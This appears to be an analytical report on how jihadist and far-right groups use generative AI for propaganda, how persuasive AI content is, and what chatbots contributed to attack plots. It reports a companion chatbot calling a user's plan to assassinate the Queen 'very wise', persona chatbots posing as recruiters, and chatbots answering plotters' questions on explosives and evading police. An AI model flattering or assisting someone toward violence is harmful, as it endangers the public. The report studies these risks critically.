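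Translation has probably lasted better. Bolpagni describes a video that a user posted in May 2025 on the same server, where more than 10,800 people had accounts. Al-Battar, a supporter outlet that had produced more than seventy such recordings, had published an Arabic reading of an al-Naba editorial. The user, or someone the user knew, added English subtitles to it using Whisper, a free speech-recognition model from OpenAI that can also translate into English. The video carried no outlet's logo. Another user praised the translation the same day.

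The text was official, the recording came from a supporter outlet, and an anonymous volunteer added the AI. Someone counting AI propaganda could reasonably include or exclude this item.

Supporters have also used AI to turn written material into audio, as Ayad reports, and to alter sound for humor. DW's *How extremist groups like 'Islamic State' are using AI* (2024) opens with an old scene from the cartoon *Family Guy* in which a character drives a van carrying a bomb. Someone had replaced the sound with a boast about heavy weapons and many ranks.

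Translation is probably the most useful thing AI does for these outlets, and it is the use that researchers are most likely to miss. Outsiders can recognize a cartoon with the wrong voice, but a competent translation gives them almost no evidence of how it was made. Ayad found a Telegram channel that posted more than 389 old Islamic State videos with Bengali subtitles between December 2025 and February 2026. Volunteers may have written the subtitles over several years, or a machine may have produced them in a week.

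### Dead leaders and dancing attackers

By early 2026, Islamic State supporters were using AI to make new videos of dead ideologues. In 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026), Ayad describes one in which Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader who died during an American raid in 2019, gives speeches again. He calls such tributes a "sanctioned" way of using AI. He probably meant that the group's admirers find them acceptable, not that the organization approved them, because his own study attributes the videos to supporters.

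Ayad's study covered 500 accounts, channels and websites but did not count the AI items they contained. Much of what he describes is conventional. One TikTok account drew more than 283,000 views with snippets of official videos from Islamic State's early years. Other supporters remake famous Islamic State films by acting out scenes with characters in the games Roblox and Minecraft, which does not involve generative AI.

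The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (September 2026) contains the largest collection of jihadist AI videos so far. Over six months, the researchers found 150 videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views, or about 36,000 per video. Most used templates that were already popular with other users. Some showed attackers in the stands at football matches, or the Moscow gunmen dancing in unison over the number of people they killed. One account posted 25 anime versions of official Islamic State releases between June and August.

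None of this material was official media, and much of it was barely jihadist. ISD sorts the makers into three types. Some support the Islamic State or al-Qaeda and want their propaganda to go viral. Others are fans of mass killers who celebrate attacks on Christians, often as revenge for attacks on Muslims. The rest are trolls who want attention. ISD doesn't say how many of the 71 accounts belong to each type, but it thinks the fans of mass killers drive much of the production. It concludes that enthusiasm for violence unites most of these users more than ideology does.

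*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes AI cartoons in which vegetables torture and kill each other. Some copy the opening of Islamic State films, and in one a carrot caliph tells his army that "the Carrot State will rise again". Two of the videos carried hashtags that Islamic State supporters use, so a count based on hashtags would include them, but Pugnana does not think committed supporters made them.

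In 2015 a central office still vetted the Islamic State's releases. By 2026 teenagers were posting clips that showed its best-known executioners as party DJs. The group may not object, but it has lost control of its image, at least on TikTok.

### Al-Qaeda compared with the Islamic State

Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, compared the Islamic State and al-Qaeda in an article that Asia Times republished in autumn 2026. She finds that both use AI for much the same tasks but think about it differently. The Islamic State wanted a caliphate it could hold and display immediately, so its followers value whatever has a visible effect now. Al-Qaeda expects a war lasting generations, so it is more patient and vets its messages carefully.

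Her evidence for the Islamic State includes the AI bulletins and the 2025 article in ISKP's magazine that called learning about AI a religious duty, a label its publisher later withdrew. For al-Qaeda, she cites images from sympathetic outlets in 2023 that were probably AI-generated and a guide to chatbots that a linked outlet published in 2024. She also describes a six-part series from 2025 in which the pro-al-Qaeda Anaziat Foundation published Arabic translations of Western writing on AI, cyberwar and strategy. A recurring question in the series was whether technology can change the nature of war or replace human will.

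Her comparison is plausible, and it fits Wells's view that al-Qaeda has put long-term survival ahead of short-term innovation. But six translated essays, all from a supporter outlet, are weak evidence for a claim about a whole movement. The number of Islamic State volunteers may also explain part of the difference. ISD's running census lists more than 107 unofficial Islamic State outlets, and a movement with that many volunteers will produce more AI content regardless of how its leaders think about time.

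One of Harmouch's own examples also supports the opposite conclusion. She notes that in July 2025 the United Nations reported that al-Shabaab was using AI to translate its messages into several languages. Because the organization itself was using AI for routine media work, this is at least as good an example of official adoption as any from the Islamic State. The translation work attracted far less notice than the newsreaders.

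ISD's *25 years after 9/11, al-Qaeda remains perennially online* (2026) reports that on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, accounts sympathetic to al-Qaeda shared clips from a new official video. Some also posted AI-generated versions of Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's former leader, who died in 2022.

### Anti-immigrant campaigns in Europe

Wells judged in 2025 that AI propaganda was more widespread on the far right than among jihadists. The evidence is mostly pictures from anti-immigrant campaigns, and political parties made many of them.

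*Generative AI and the German Far Right* (Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the most thorough study, collected 883 posts with AI content from 92 accounts between April 2023 and November 2024. More than 350 came from channels associated with Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). The rest came from sympathetic magazines, Facebook groups, music channels and individuals. The collection includes 102 AI-made music videos and three invented female influencers, who shared personal details and commented on the news.

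The AfD, unlike a neo-Nazi cell, is a legal party that contests elections, but its repeated use of generative AI makes it a clear case of adoption. One of its members of parliament posted the party's first known AI image in August 2022, and its accounts published more than 50 AI posts in October 2024 alone. The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that the party often used an outside media agency to make such content. No jihadist media office is known to have used AI so thoroughly in making images.

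There are similar examples in several other countries:

- In France the politician Éric Zemmour posted a video of AI images that blamed President Macron for "mass immigration", according to EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*. The National Rally's 2024 campaign for the European elections also used them.
- In Italy the far right circulated realistic pictures of women and children eating insects, as described in the Irish Examiner's *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe*.
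- In Poland the Confederation party organized anti-migration demonstrations through Facebook events. Most of the events had AI-generated banners, with a burning car, a man holding a petrol bomb and men of colour with aggressive faces, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic networks fuel Poland’s border vigilante movement* (2026).
- In Ireland, Baele notes, far-right groups spread pictures of muscular white Irishmen marching together during the Dublin riots.
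- In Britain far-right accounts shared images that portrayed Muslims as a threat while protesters gathered outside asylum hotels, according to evidence to MPs reported in The Independent's *Fake AI images stoking anti-immigration protests outside hotels*. In early 2026 the small party Advance UK funded an AI-generated rapper. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that the party's by-election video had almost 250,000 views.

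These campaigns mostly use AI to show things they have no photographs of. In March 2024 the AfD politician Maximilian Krah posted an AI picture of an endless crowd of migrants, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025). Invented scenes like this suit the far right because they can illustrate fears its audience already has. They suit the Islamic State less well, because it needed real scenes to prove that it governed.

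Some people who make AI-generated anti-migrant posts may not fear migrants themselves. *Grok Chose Reform*, published in the newsletter endhitz, describes a Sri Lankan influencer who claimed to have earned $300,000 from 128 Facebook pages that aimed such posts at British readers.

Examples from openly violent groups are much scarcer. Besides the neo-Nazi pictures on Telegram, Pugnana's study includes an account that referred to the Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi terrorist group, and posted a picture of a vegetable urging people to join. It is unknown whether the account's owner had any contact with the group. Neo-Nazi networks may use more AI than these examples suggest, since they organize partly in closed chats, while parties have to campaign in public. But the evidence that the far right is ahead of the jihadists is much stronger for parties than for terrorists.

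### The 2% figure and other counts

In *Exploiting the Algorithm*, Sibley and Bowes counted the X posts of seven British far-right groups and activists between January and 9 May 2025, starting later for some. Of 4,664 posts, 62 (1.3%) had AI content. The share was about 2% for Britain First (27 of 1,192 posts), the activist Tommy Robinson (16 of 818) and Patriotic Alternative (4 of 212). It was lower for the other four, one of which, an account that harasses asylum seekers, had none in 182 posts. Wells cited this study when he reported that AI content appeared in around 2% of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities, but that figure is correct for only the first three.

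Even that figure may slightly overstate the use of AI in propaganda. Sibley and Bowes marked eight of the 62 as only potentially AI-made, and one of the two spikes in their data came when Britain First's leaders posted about Grok, the chatbot built into X, which they thought was too left-wing. The figure could also be too low, because nobody can tell from a post whether a chatbot drafted its text.

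According to endhitz, the researchers Kruschinski and Votta studied nearly 65,000 posts from more than 3,000 accounts during the 2025 German and Dutch elections and found AI visuals in 1.3% to 1.4% of them, nearly the same percentage as for the British far right. The British far right may therefore have been using AI about as much as political accounts generally did, though the close match is partly coincidence because the countries and methods differ.

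Other researchers have collected AI posts without measuring what share of all posts they make up. For example, the nonprofit CyberWell gathered 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts that together had 30 million views, according to PPC Land's *AI-generated antisemitism hit 30 million views as platforms fall behind* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | AI items found | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
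| Tech Against Terrorism | 2023 | more than 5,000 | "small fraction" |
| Criezis | published February 2024 | 286 pictures | unknown |
| Hiller and Maristany de las Casas | April 2023 to November 2024 | 883 posts | unknown |
| Sibley and Bowes | January to May 2025 | 62 posts | 1.3% |
| Kruschinski and Votta | 2025 elections | not given by endhitz | 1.3–1.4% |
| CyberWell | January 2025 to February 2026 | 307 posts | unknown |
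| ISD | six months in 2026 | 150 videos | unknown |

The totals in the third column mostly reflect how long people looked and where. They fall from top to bottom, but AI propaganda clearly has not collapsed since 2023. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas aimed for about 200 posts per platform, so they largely chose the size of their collection. ISD's researchers searched for the names of attackers and then watched what TikTok recommended. This method is good for finding the videos but not for estimating how common they are. It also probably inflates average views, because TikTok is more likely to recommend a video that is already doing well.

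The two percentages are also from 2025. Tools for making video have improved a lot since then, and low-quality AI-generated content has spread across TikTok as a whole, so the share is probably higher now, though any estimate of the increase would be a guess.

The other weakness is that AI-generated posts are hard to identify. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas looked for deformed hands, garbled lettering, glossy skin and unlikely scenes, such as German ministers living on the street. They also used a detection service that closed in January 2025. The visible signs became harder to find during the study, and the researchers think they missed some posts. Platform labels helped little because only 4% of the posts had an AI label. The method could also mistake ordinary photo editing for AI, for example in a glossy picture of a homeless minister.

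### How to measure the share

A better count would start from a fixed list of publishers instead of a search for AI. For the Islamic State, the list could include its official outlets and the 107 or so in ISD's census. For the far right, it would name organizations and separate parties from violent groups. Researchers would then collect everything those publishers released in one month, as Charlie Winter did for the Islamic State's official media in 2015 and 2019. They would report official and supporter media separately.

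They would also need to know how often they were wrong. One way is to run the same checks on material that the same outlets published before 2022, when almost none of it can have been AI-made, and see how much gets flagged anyway. Another is to run them on items known to be AI-made and see how many get through. If *f* is the share of posts flagged, *a* the share of ordinary posts flagged by mistake and *d* the share of AI posts caught, then

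true share = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

If the checks catch 70% of AI posts, wrongly flag 1% of other posts and flag 2% of the month's posts overall, the true share of AI posts is 0.01 / 0.69, or about 1.4%. If they wrongly flagged 2% of other posts instead, the same result would be consistent with no AI posts at all, so even a small error rate can obscure a share this low. A random sample of about 3,000 posts would estimate a figure near 2% to within half a percentage point, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

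The share of posts that use AI is an incomplete measure of adoption, because one prolific account can supply most of those posts, as Criezis found. Counting how many outlets use AI month after month would be a better measure.

Neither count would detect AI translation. Researchers could look for it by tracking how quickly each issue of al-Naba appears in Bengali, Kurdish or English, and how many languages it reaches. If a three-person outlet that used to take a week to translate an issue starts publishing in five languages on the same day, it has almost certainly stopped translating by hand. This method would still miss chatbot drafts that a human editor has rewritten. Evidence of those has to come from seized computers, defectors or AI companies' records.

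## Whether AI-made propaganda wins more people

Counting AI posts measures what extremists publish but does not show whether the posts bring in recruits. For a post to win a recruit, someone has to make it, people have to see it, it has to change or harden their views, and one of them has to join a group or plan violence. Researchers have run good experiments on making content and changing views, and they know something about how content gets seen, but they have almost no evidence on joining.

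### Text that passes for real

Stéphane Baele, Elahe Naserian and Gabriel Katz tested whether a language model could imitate extremists well enough to fool people who study them. They generated paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and posts in the style of forums for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Then they showed a mix of real and fake texts to academics who had published peer-reviewed work on this kind of language.

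Academics who did not know that AI had written any of the texts judged 87% of the fake Islamic State paragraphs to be the group's own, one point more than for the genuine ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from CREST, a British centre for security research. When the researchers warned them about AI text, the academics did only slightly better than guessing. The published version of the study, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, 2024), concludes that the texts confused "world-leading experts".

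The experiment is dated, since the team had finished it by 2022. Their model also produced a lot of unusable text. Most of the usable text needed small corrections from someone who knew the jargon, and longer passages made less sense. Today's models write much better, and readers still struggle to recognize their writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts of academic writing. They recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, where guessing would give 50%.

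The experts judged whether a paragraph sounded like the Islamic State, which is weak evidence of whether it would persuade anyone. Most people who read a genuine Islamic State magazine do not join the group, and a perfect imitation should fail to recruit readers just as often.

A study of a Russian propaganda site comes closer to testing persuasion. In it, 880 American adults read articles about the invasion of Ukraine from before or after the site began using AI. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that readers found the two sets about equally convincing and the site equally credible. AI had let the site nearly double its range of topics.

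Extremists may have more credibility to lose by using AI. In VOX-Pol's *AI Extremism* (2024), Baele and Lewys Brace describe a "legitimacy hazard", in which followers discover that a supposed scholar's words came from a machine, and "authenticity depletion", in which a group that relies on synthetic content starts to seem inauthentic. They expect groups that care about religious authority to use AI for peripheral material but not for doctrinal texts. Islamic State supporters have roughly followed this pattern.

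### Getting it seen

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a popular online post may reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but hardly any post is a hundred times as persuasive. An ordinary message that many people see therefore usually persuades more people than a brilliant one that few see.

AI propaganda can reach a very large audience. Supporters of the Islamist preacher Muhammad Qasim used faked videos and voices in which Muslim scholars, and even Barack Obama, appeared to endorse him as the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect. The campaign's three main hashtags had more than 540 million views on TikTok, according to VOX-Pol. But one person can account for many views, and no one knows how many of the viewers believed any of it.

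Chatbots face a different problem because the subject has to come up in conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. They chose the topic because it is easy to raise when people discuss work or money.

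Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the people in this group had never encountered the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% still had not encountered it by the end. A chatbot designed to promote a caliphate would have far fewer chances to raise the subject.

### Changing a view

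Chatbots are fairly good at persuading people in conversations about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which were instructed to persuade them to take a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

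The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about three points further than a 200-word message written by the same model. Giving the models personal information added less than half a point, though many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each reader. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence added much more, but the models that did this most also made more false claims.

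The researchers also trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A group could run such a model without any company's permission. But the training used more than 56,000 earlier conversations in which the researchers had measured how far each person's opinion moved, and an extremist outlet would struggle to collect similar data.

Newer models beat skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare and gave them cash bonuses. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, but they lost again.

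AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a human debater. Normally it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to come mainly from making more claims, and the false claims persuaded people about as well as the true ones.

The experiments apply more to chatbots than to most AI-made propaganda. A TikTok clip of dancing gunmen contains no argument, and a subtitled speech cannot answer a viewer's doubts. The experiments most resemble a human recruiter's private conversations, which extremist organizations do not yet seem to have automated on any scale.

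The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debating study, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion was also much weaker when nobody had asked for it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot with secret instructions to persuade had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks, a unit that measures change against how widely people's views differ. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much. Users partly noticed the secret persuasion, rating that chatbot as more biased and being less inclined to keep using it.

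### From an opinion to an act

Propagandists care more about what people do than what they say in surveys. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

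The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects in either experiment. The chatbot mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but it won signatures mainly from people who already did. The finding about signatures should be more useful to an extremist recruiter, because extremist channels have many sympathizers who agree with the cause but do nothing for it.

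There are good reasons to doubt that these effects carry over to joining a violent group. Joining ISKP is a far bigger commitment than signing a petition, because a recruit can lose his family, his freedom or his life. Researchers also tend to pick issues on which people are open to persuasion, and very few people are undecided about mass murder. Participants were paid to pay attention, and most results were measured minutes after the conversation. When the debating team tested donations to charity, AI raised far more than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to give. Joining a group usually takes months and often requires members to vouch for the recruit.

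The experiments also report average effects. Recruits are a tiny and unusual minority, so propaganda could work on a few people while leaving almost everyone else unmoved. A survey of several thousand ordinary adults would probably include none of those few.

### A worked example with invented numbers

ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence* calls terrorism "a numbers game" and argues that the Islamic State would consider AI well worth the effort for even a handful of extra plots a year.

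The arithmetic is easy to set out. If *V* people see a group's propaganda, and the chance that a viewer joins rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then

extra recruits = *V* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose 10 million people see a group's clips in a year and one viewer in a million joins. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Viewers | Recruits per million viewers | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 million | 1.0 | 10 |
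| AI makes the clips 20% more effective | 10 million | 1.2 | 12 |
| AI doubles the audience, and new viewers are just as receptive | 20 million | 1.0 | 20 |
| AI doubles the audience, but new viewers are a fifth as receptive | 20 million | 0.6 | 12 |
| AI makes the group look fake | 10 million | 0.8 | 8 |

Doubling the audience for propaganda would win the most recruits only if the new viewers were as interested as the existing ones. They probably would not be, because the people most drawn to a violent movement tend to seek out its material already.

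The numbers-game argument is right that a small effect would matter, because even two extra recruits could kill a lot of people. But it does not show that AI has such an effect, and it would apply equally well to a better camera or a catchier song. An effect this small would be nearly impossible to detect. A group that averages ten recruits a year will get between 7 and 13 in most years by chance alone. An experiment with a good chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 recruits per million would need about 430 million people in each group. So the sceptics' point that nobody has found an effect on recruitment does little to rule out a small one.

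### Companions that agree

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when British colonial forces killed Indian civilians. In the weeks before, he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend he had created in the Replika app. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the reply was "That's very wise". Days before the attack, he asked whether he would manage it, and the answer was yes.

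Chail told the chatbot about his plan, and it encouraged him. That may have strengthened his resolve, but no one can know whether he would have acted without it. The messages therefore don't support ICCT's claim that AI played a pivotal role in the plot. Chail had mental health problems and imagined himself as a villain from *Star Wars*. The case involved no organization or propaganda.

An ICCT paper argues that companion apps that radicalize vulnerable people by accident are a more likely threat than AI-made propaganda, because people tend to treat programs as if they had feelings. Computer scientists at MIT noticed this in the 1960s, when people talked that way about a simple program called ELIZA. Companion apps also tend to tell lonely users what they want to hear. Police would find this kind of radicalization hard to notice, since the user need never contact an extremist.

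*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) looks at a different kind of chatbot, one that plays an extremist. On Character.ai, a site where users create and talk to AI personas, a chatbot posing as an Islamic State commander had tried to recruit Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government. Allen talked to a chatbot modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, which suggested an Australian neo-Nazi group as a good place to start. Another, named after the Christchurch attacker, claimed to be a thermal camera from the future. An investigator at the research firm Graphika also found chatbots that imitated dead or jailed Islamic State militants, according to The Jerusalem Post.

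Allen found no evidence that genuine extremists had made the Character.ai personas, and some were clearly jokes. By December 2025 he knew of only one confirmed case, Chail's, in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalize himself towards violence, though a French case then before the courts appeared similar. He also noted that a would-be recruit still has to find the chatbot and keep talking to it, a difficulty that will remain until such chatbots can approach people themselves. By that December, attackers and plotters in several countries had asked chatbots for practical help, but this does not show that chatbots had won them over.

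The persuasion experiments are weak evidence about companions like Sarai. They tested chatbots that tried to win people over to a position, mostly in a single sitting, whereas Sarai agreed with Chail for weeks. The closest result is that chatbots got people who already supported a petition to sign it. This makes it plausible that a companion could push someone to act on views they already hold, but attempting an attack with a crossbow is a much bigger step than signing a petition.

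### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the media histories of people who joined a group or planned an attack, which police could reconstruct from seized phones, chatbot logs and platform records. Many phones hold thousands of images, which are hard to sort by hand. *More is More* (Baele, Brace and Naserian, 2025) shows how software can group and label thousands of pictures from incel platforms, and the same methods could sort the images on seized phones. The study did not test propaganda on anyone.

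Histories of recruits alone would be misleading, though, because AI content is now so common that almost every young recruit will have seen some. Researchers would need a comparison group of people who followed the same channels but did not join. If 60 of 100 recruits had watched AI-made videos, and so had 60 of 100 similar followers who did not join, the videos probably made no difference. Researchers would also need to know when each recruit started watching, because AI-made tributes to al-Baghdadi did not recruit someone who first watched them after deciding to travel.

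Researchers could also test the effect of AI translation. If a supporter outlet suddenly begins publishing in Bengali, they could check whether arrests and attempts to travel rise among Bengali speakers but not among speakers of languages the outlet has not added. There would be few cases, and police attention can shift for other reasons, so researchers would need data from several outlets over several years to learn much. For companion chatbots, the companies that run them could check, in cases that end in a conviction, whether the user mentioned violence before the chatbot did.

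## What chatbots have contributed to attack plots

The evidence that people ask chatbots for help with attacks is stronger than the evidence that chatbots win anyone over to a cause. Police keep finding these conversations, and since the start of 2025 they have found enough for several organizations to keep lists. The lists leave little doubt that plotters use chatbots, but it is much harder to tell whether any attack would have gone differently without one.

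### Counting the plots

The narrowest count comes from ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. They then examined twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part and compared them with experts' predictions. Presumably one of the twelve falls outside that period or region. The study is about whether AI helps people prepare violence, so it excludes sympathizers who use AI only to make posters.

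Renard and colleagues write that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature" of terrorist activities. They rely on eleven plots in almost two years, research into propaganda, and Juelich's interviews in Nigeria. The plots would be weak evidence by themselves, given that the EU alone had 22 completed attacks in 2025.

Tech Against Terrorism gives a much larger count. Its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) mentions more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The count combines terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence, and mass violence is broad enough to include a school shooting with no political aim. *Guardrails Under Test*, the organization's article in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, repeats the figures in a passage about terrorists without mentioning mass violence,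 so a reader could easily take all the cases for terrorist plots. The deaths are linked to AI only in that the attackers had used it, which does not show that AI caused them.

Journalists define the category even more broadly. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) includes a picture of the fire that destroyed much of Pacific Palisades in California, because the arson suspect had asked ChatGPT for images of burning cities.

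In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) use their own database of that year's cases to describe what plotters did with the tools. Some sought information on subjects ranging from explosives to keeping their plans secret. Others made pictures of the attack they had in mind or refined their tactics in conversation with a chatbot. Broekaert and Webber study the benefits as the perpetrators saw them. This is sensible, but perpetrators may overestimate those benefits, as many people who use chatbots at work do.

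### Some of the cases

In January 2025 a man died by suicide in Las Vegas in a Tesla Cybertruck explosion. ASIS reports that he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and evading the police. He was a serving special forces soldier, so he was not a beginner. He left notes with political complaints, but no organization was behind him, and the case looks more like a suicide staged for attention than terrorism.

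In April 2025, Austrian police found the ChatGPT logs of an 18-year-old in Vienna who sympathized with the Islamic State. Despite that sympathy, he was a lone actor unless he had a handler. If he was planning an attack, the case counts as terrorism under any definition.

The next month a 16-year-old stabbed three female classmates at his school in Pirkkala, Finland, after spending months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. No organization seems to have been involved. ASIS notes that the attack resembled other violence by men who hate women. Whether it was terrorism depends on whether that hatred counts as a political cause. A knife attack at a school the attacker attends takes almost no technical knowledge, so if the chatbot contributed anything, it was probably by keeping him writing and planning.

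In June 2025, New York police arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. He said he had "used AI" to help make it, according to Wells.

Also in 2025, French police arrested a 17-year-old student in the Sarthe, the area around Le Mans, who had allegedly planned attacks on embassies, government institutions and schools (Euronews, 2026). Investigators found a pledge of allegiance to the Islamic State and lists of possible targets, according to *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*, an opinion article in The Daily Wire. A person can write a pledge alone, so this too was probably a lone actor's plot, and it was plainly a terrorist one.

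The Delhi case is different because it involved an organization. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort, killing several people. India's National Investigation Agency filed its charge sheet in May 2026. According to CSIS's description of the charge sheet, the main accused had links to al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent and had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, calls the group an al-Qaeda-aligned cell. "Linked" and "aligned" are weaker than "directed", but a group carried out this attack, not an individual. Since a car exploded, not a rocket, it isn't obvious that anything the main accused learned about rockets contributed to the deaths.

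In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager who had allegedly used AI in planning an attack on a school. Renard and colleagues begin with this case, which is the newest. The OECD's *Montreal Minor Arrested for Allegedly Using AI to Plan School Attack* (2026) adds that he had posted threats against various groups on Telegram and that the arrest followed a tip from the FBI. The Daily Wire links the case to neo-Nazi ideas.

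| Case | Cause | Organization | Terrorism? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | despair, some politics | none | doubtful | explosion, driver dead |
| Vienna, April 2025 | Islamic State | no sign of direction | yes, if he planned an attack | arrest |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | apparently misogyny | none known | arguable | three people stabbed |
| New York, June 2025 | unclear | none known | doubtful | bomb thrown, arrest |
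| Sarthe, 2025 | Islamic State | pledge only | yes | arrest |
| Delhi, November 2025 | al-Qaeda | linked to a branch | yes | deadly explosion |
| Montreal, August 2026 | reportedly neo-Nazi | none known | police allege it | arrest |

The seven suspects' causes had little in common, but four of the suspects were 18 or younger. In all seven cases, the reported chatbot use came during preparation. None of the suspects is known to have consulted a chatbot during an attack, as Boko Haram's commanders did.

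### Why a chat log proves so little

*Guardrails Under Test* measures uplift against what a web search would provide and counts wrong answers as no uplift. Its definition includes reaching the same result faster or more reliably, so it covers some of what other researchers would call efficiency. If ChatGPT saved a plotter a week of reading, that would count as uplift even if he would have built the same bomb without it.

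A chat log contains what someone asked and what the chatbot replied. To establish whether the chatbot made that person more capable of an attack, an investigator also has to know whether the answer was right, whether the person acted on it, and what they would have done without it. Court files seldom cover the last point because prosecutors don't need it. They can use a question about explosives as evidence of intent whether or not the answer was useful.

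In the Delhi case, the accused apparently also used YouTube and may have learned more from it. The New York suspect's remark is a claim by a man under arrest. The OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025) reports that the French teenager and his lawyer both confirmed that ChatGPT had influenced his radicalization and planning. But the OECD entry is AI-generated, and a young defendant has a motive to shift some of the blame to a chatbot.

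Police would also find more chat logs every year even if chatbots were useless to terrorists. Suppose that ten attacks happen every year and that chatbots make no difference. If 5% of attackers use chatbots in one year and 60% do two years later, the number of attacks "involving AI" will rise from about one every two years to six a year, while the total stays at ten. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that there will probably be many more attacks that involve AI, but that nobody can say there will be many more because of it.

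This makes the word "surges" in Broekaert and Webber's title hard to interpret, because the number of cases would have grown either way.

*Guardrails Under Test* points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier and include only the cases that led to a charge. The lists may therefore understate how many plotters use AI while exaggerating how much it helps them.

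### A patient adviser

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he worries that chatbots can discuss it with the user. He told DW that it is one thing to find a bomb-making manual and "quite another to have a bomb-making coach".

*Guardrails Under Test* develops the same idea into an objection to the sceptics, who imagine a single disclosure that enables someone to build a weapon he otherwise could not. A chatbot that refuses to provide that information may still sharpen a person's reasons for choosing a target, correct a misunderstanding, talk him past a moment of doubt, or treat his project as serious when everyone he knows would not. These effects add up over a long exchange. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, thinks the process starts before any planning, because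 AI can validate a person's grievances and push him towards something he already believes.

I find this the best argument that chatbots matter, and the cases cannot test it.

  

Most people who think about violence give up, and those who do never appear in a database. If a chatbot helps someone continue when he would otherwise have lost interest after a week of confusing search results, the police see one more plotter with an ordinary plan. Wells looked for plots that were too clever for the people behind them. That method would miss this effect, which would show up in the number of plots rather than their quality.

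*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 official reports from the security services of 23 EU states and finds a threat that was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". But most of those reports came out in 2025, so they largely describe the period before AI cases began to accumulate.

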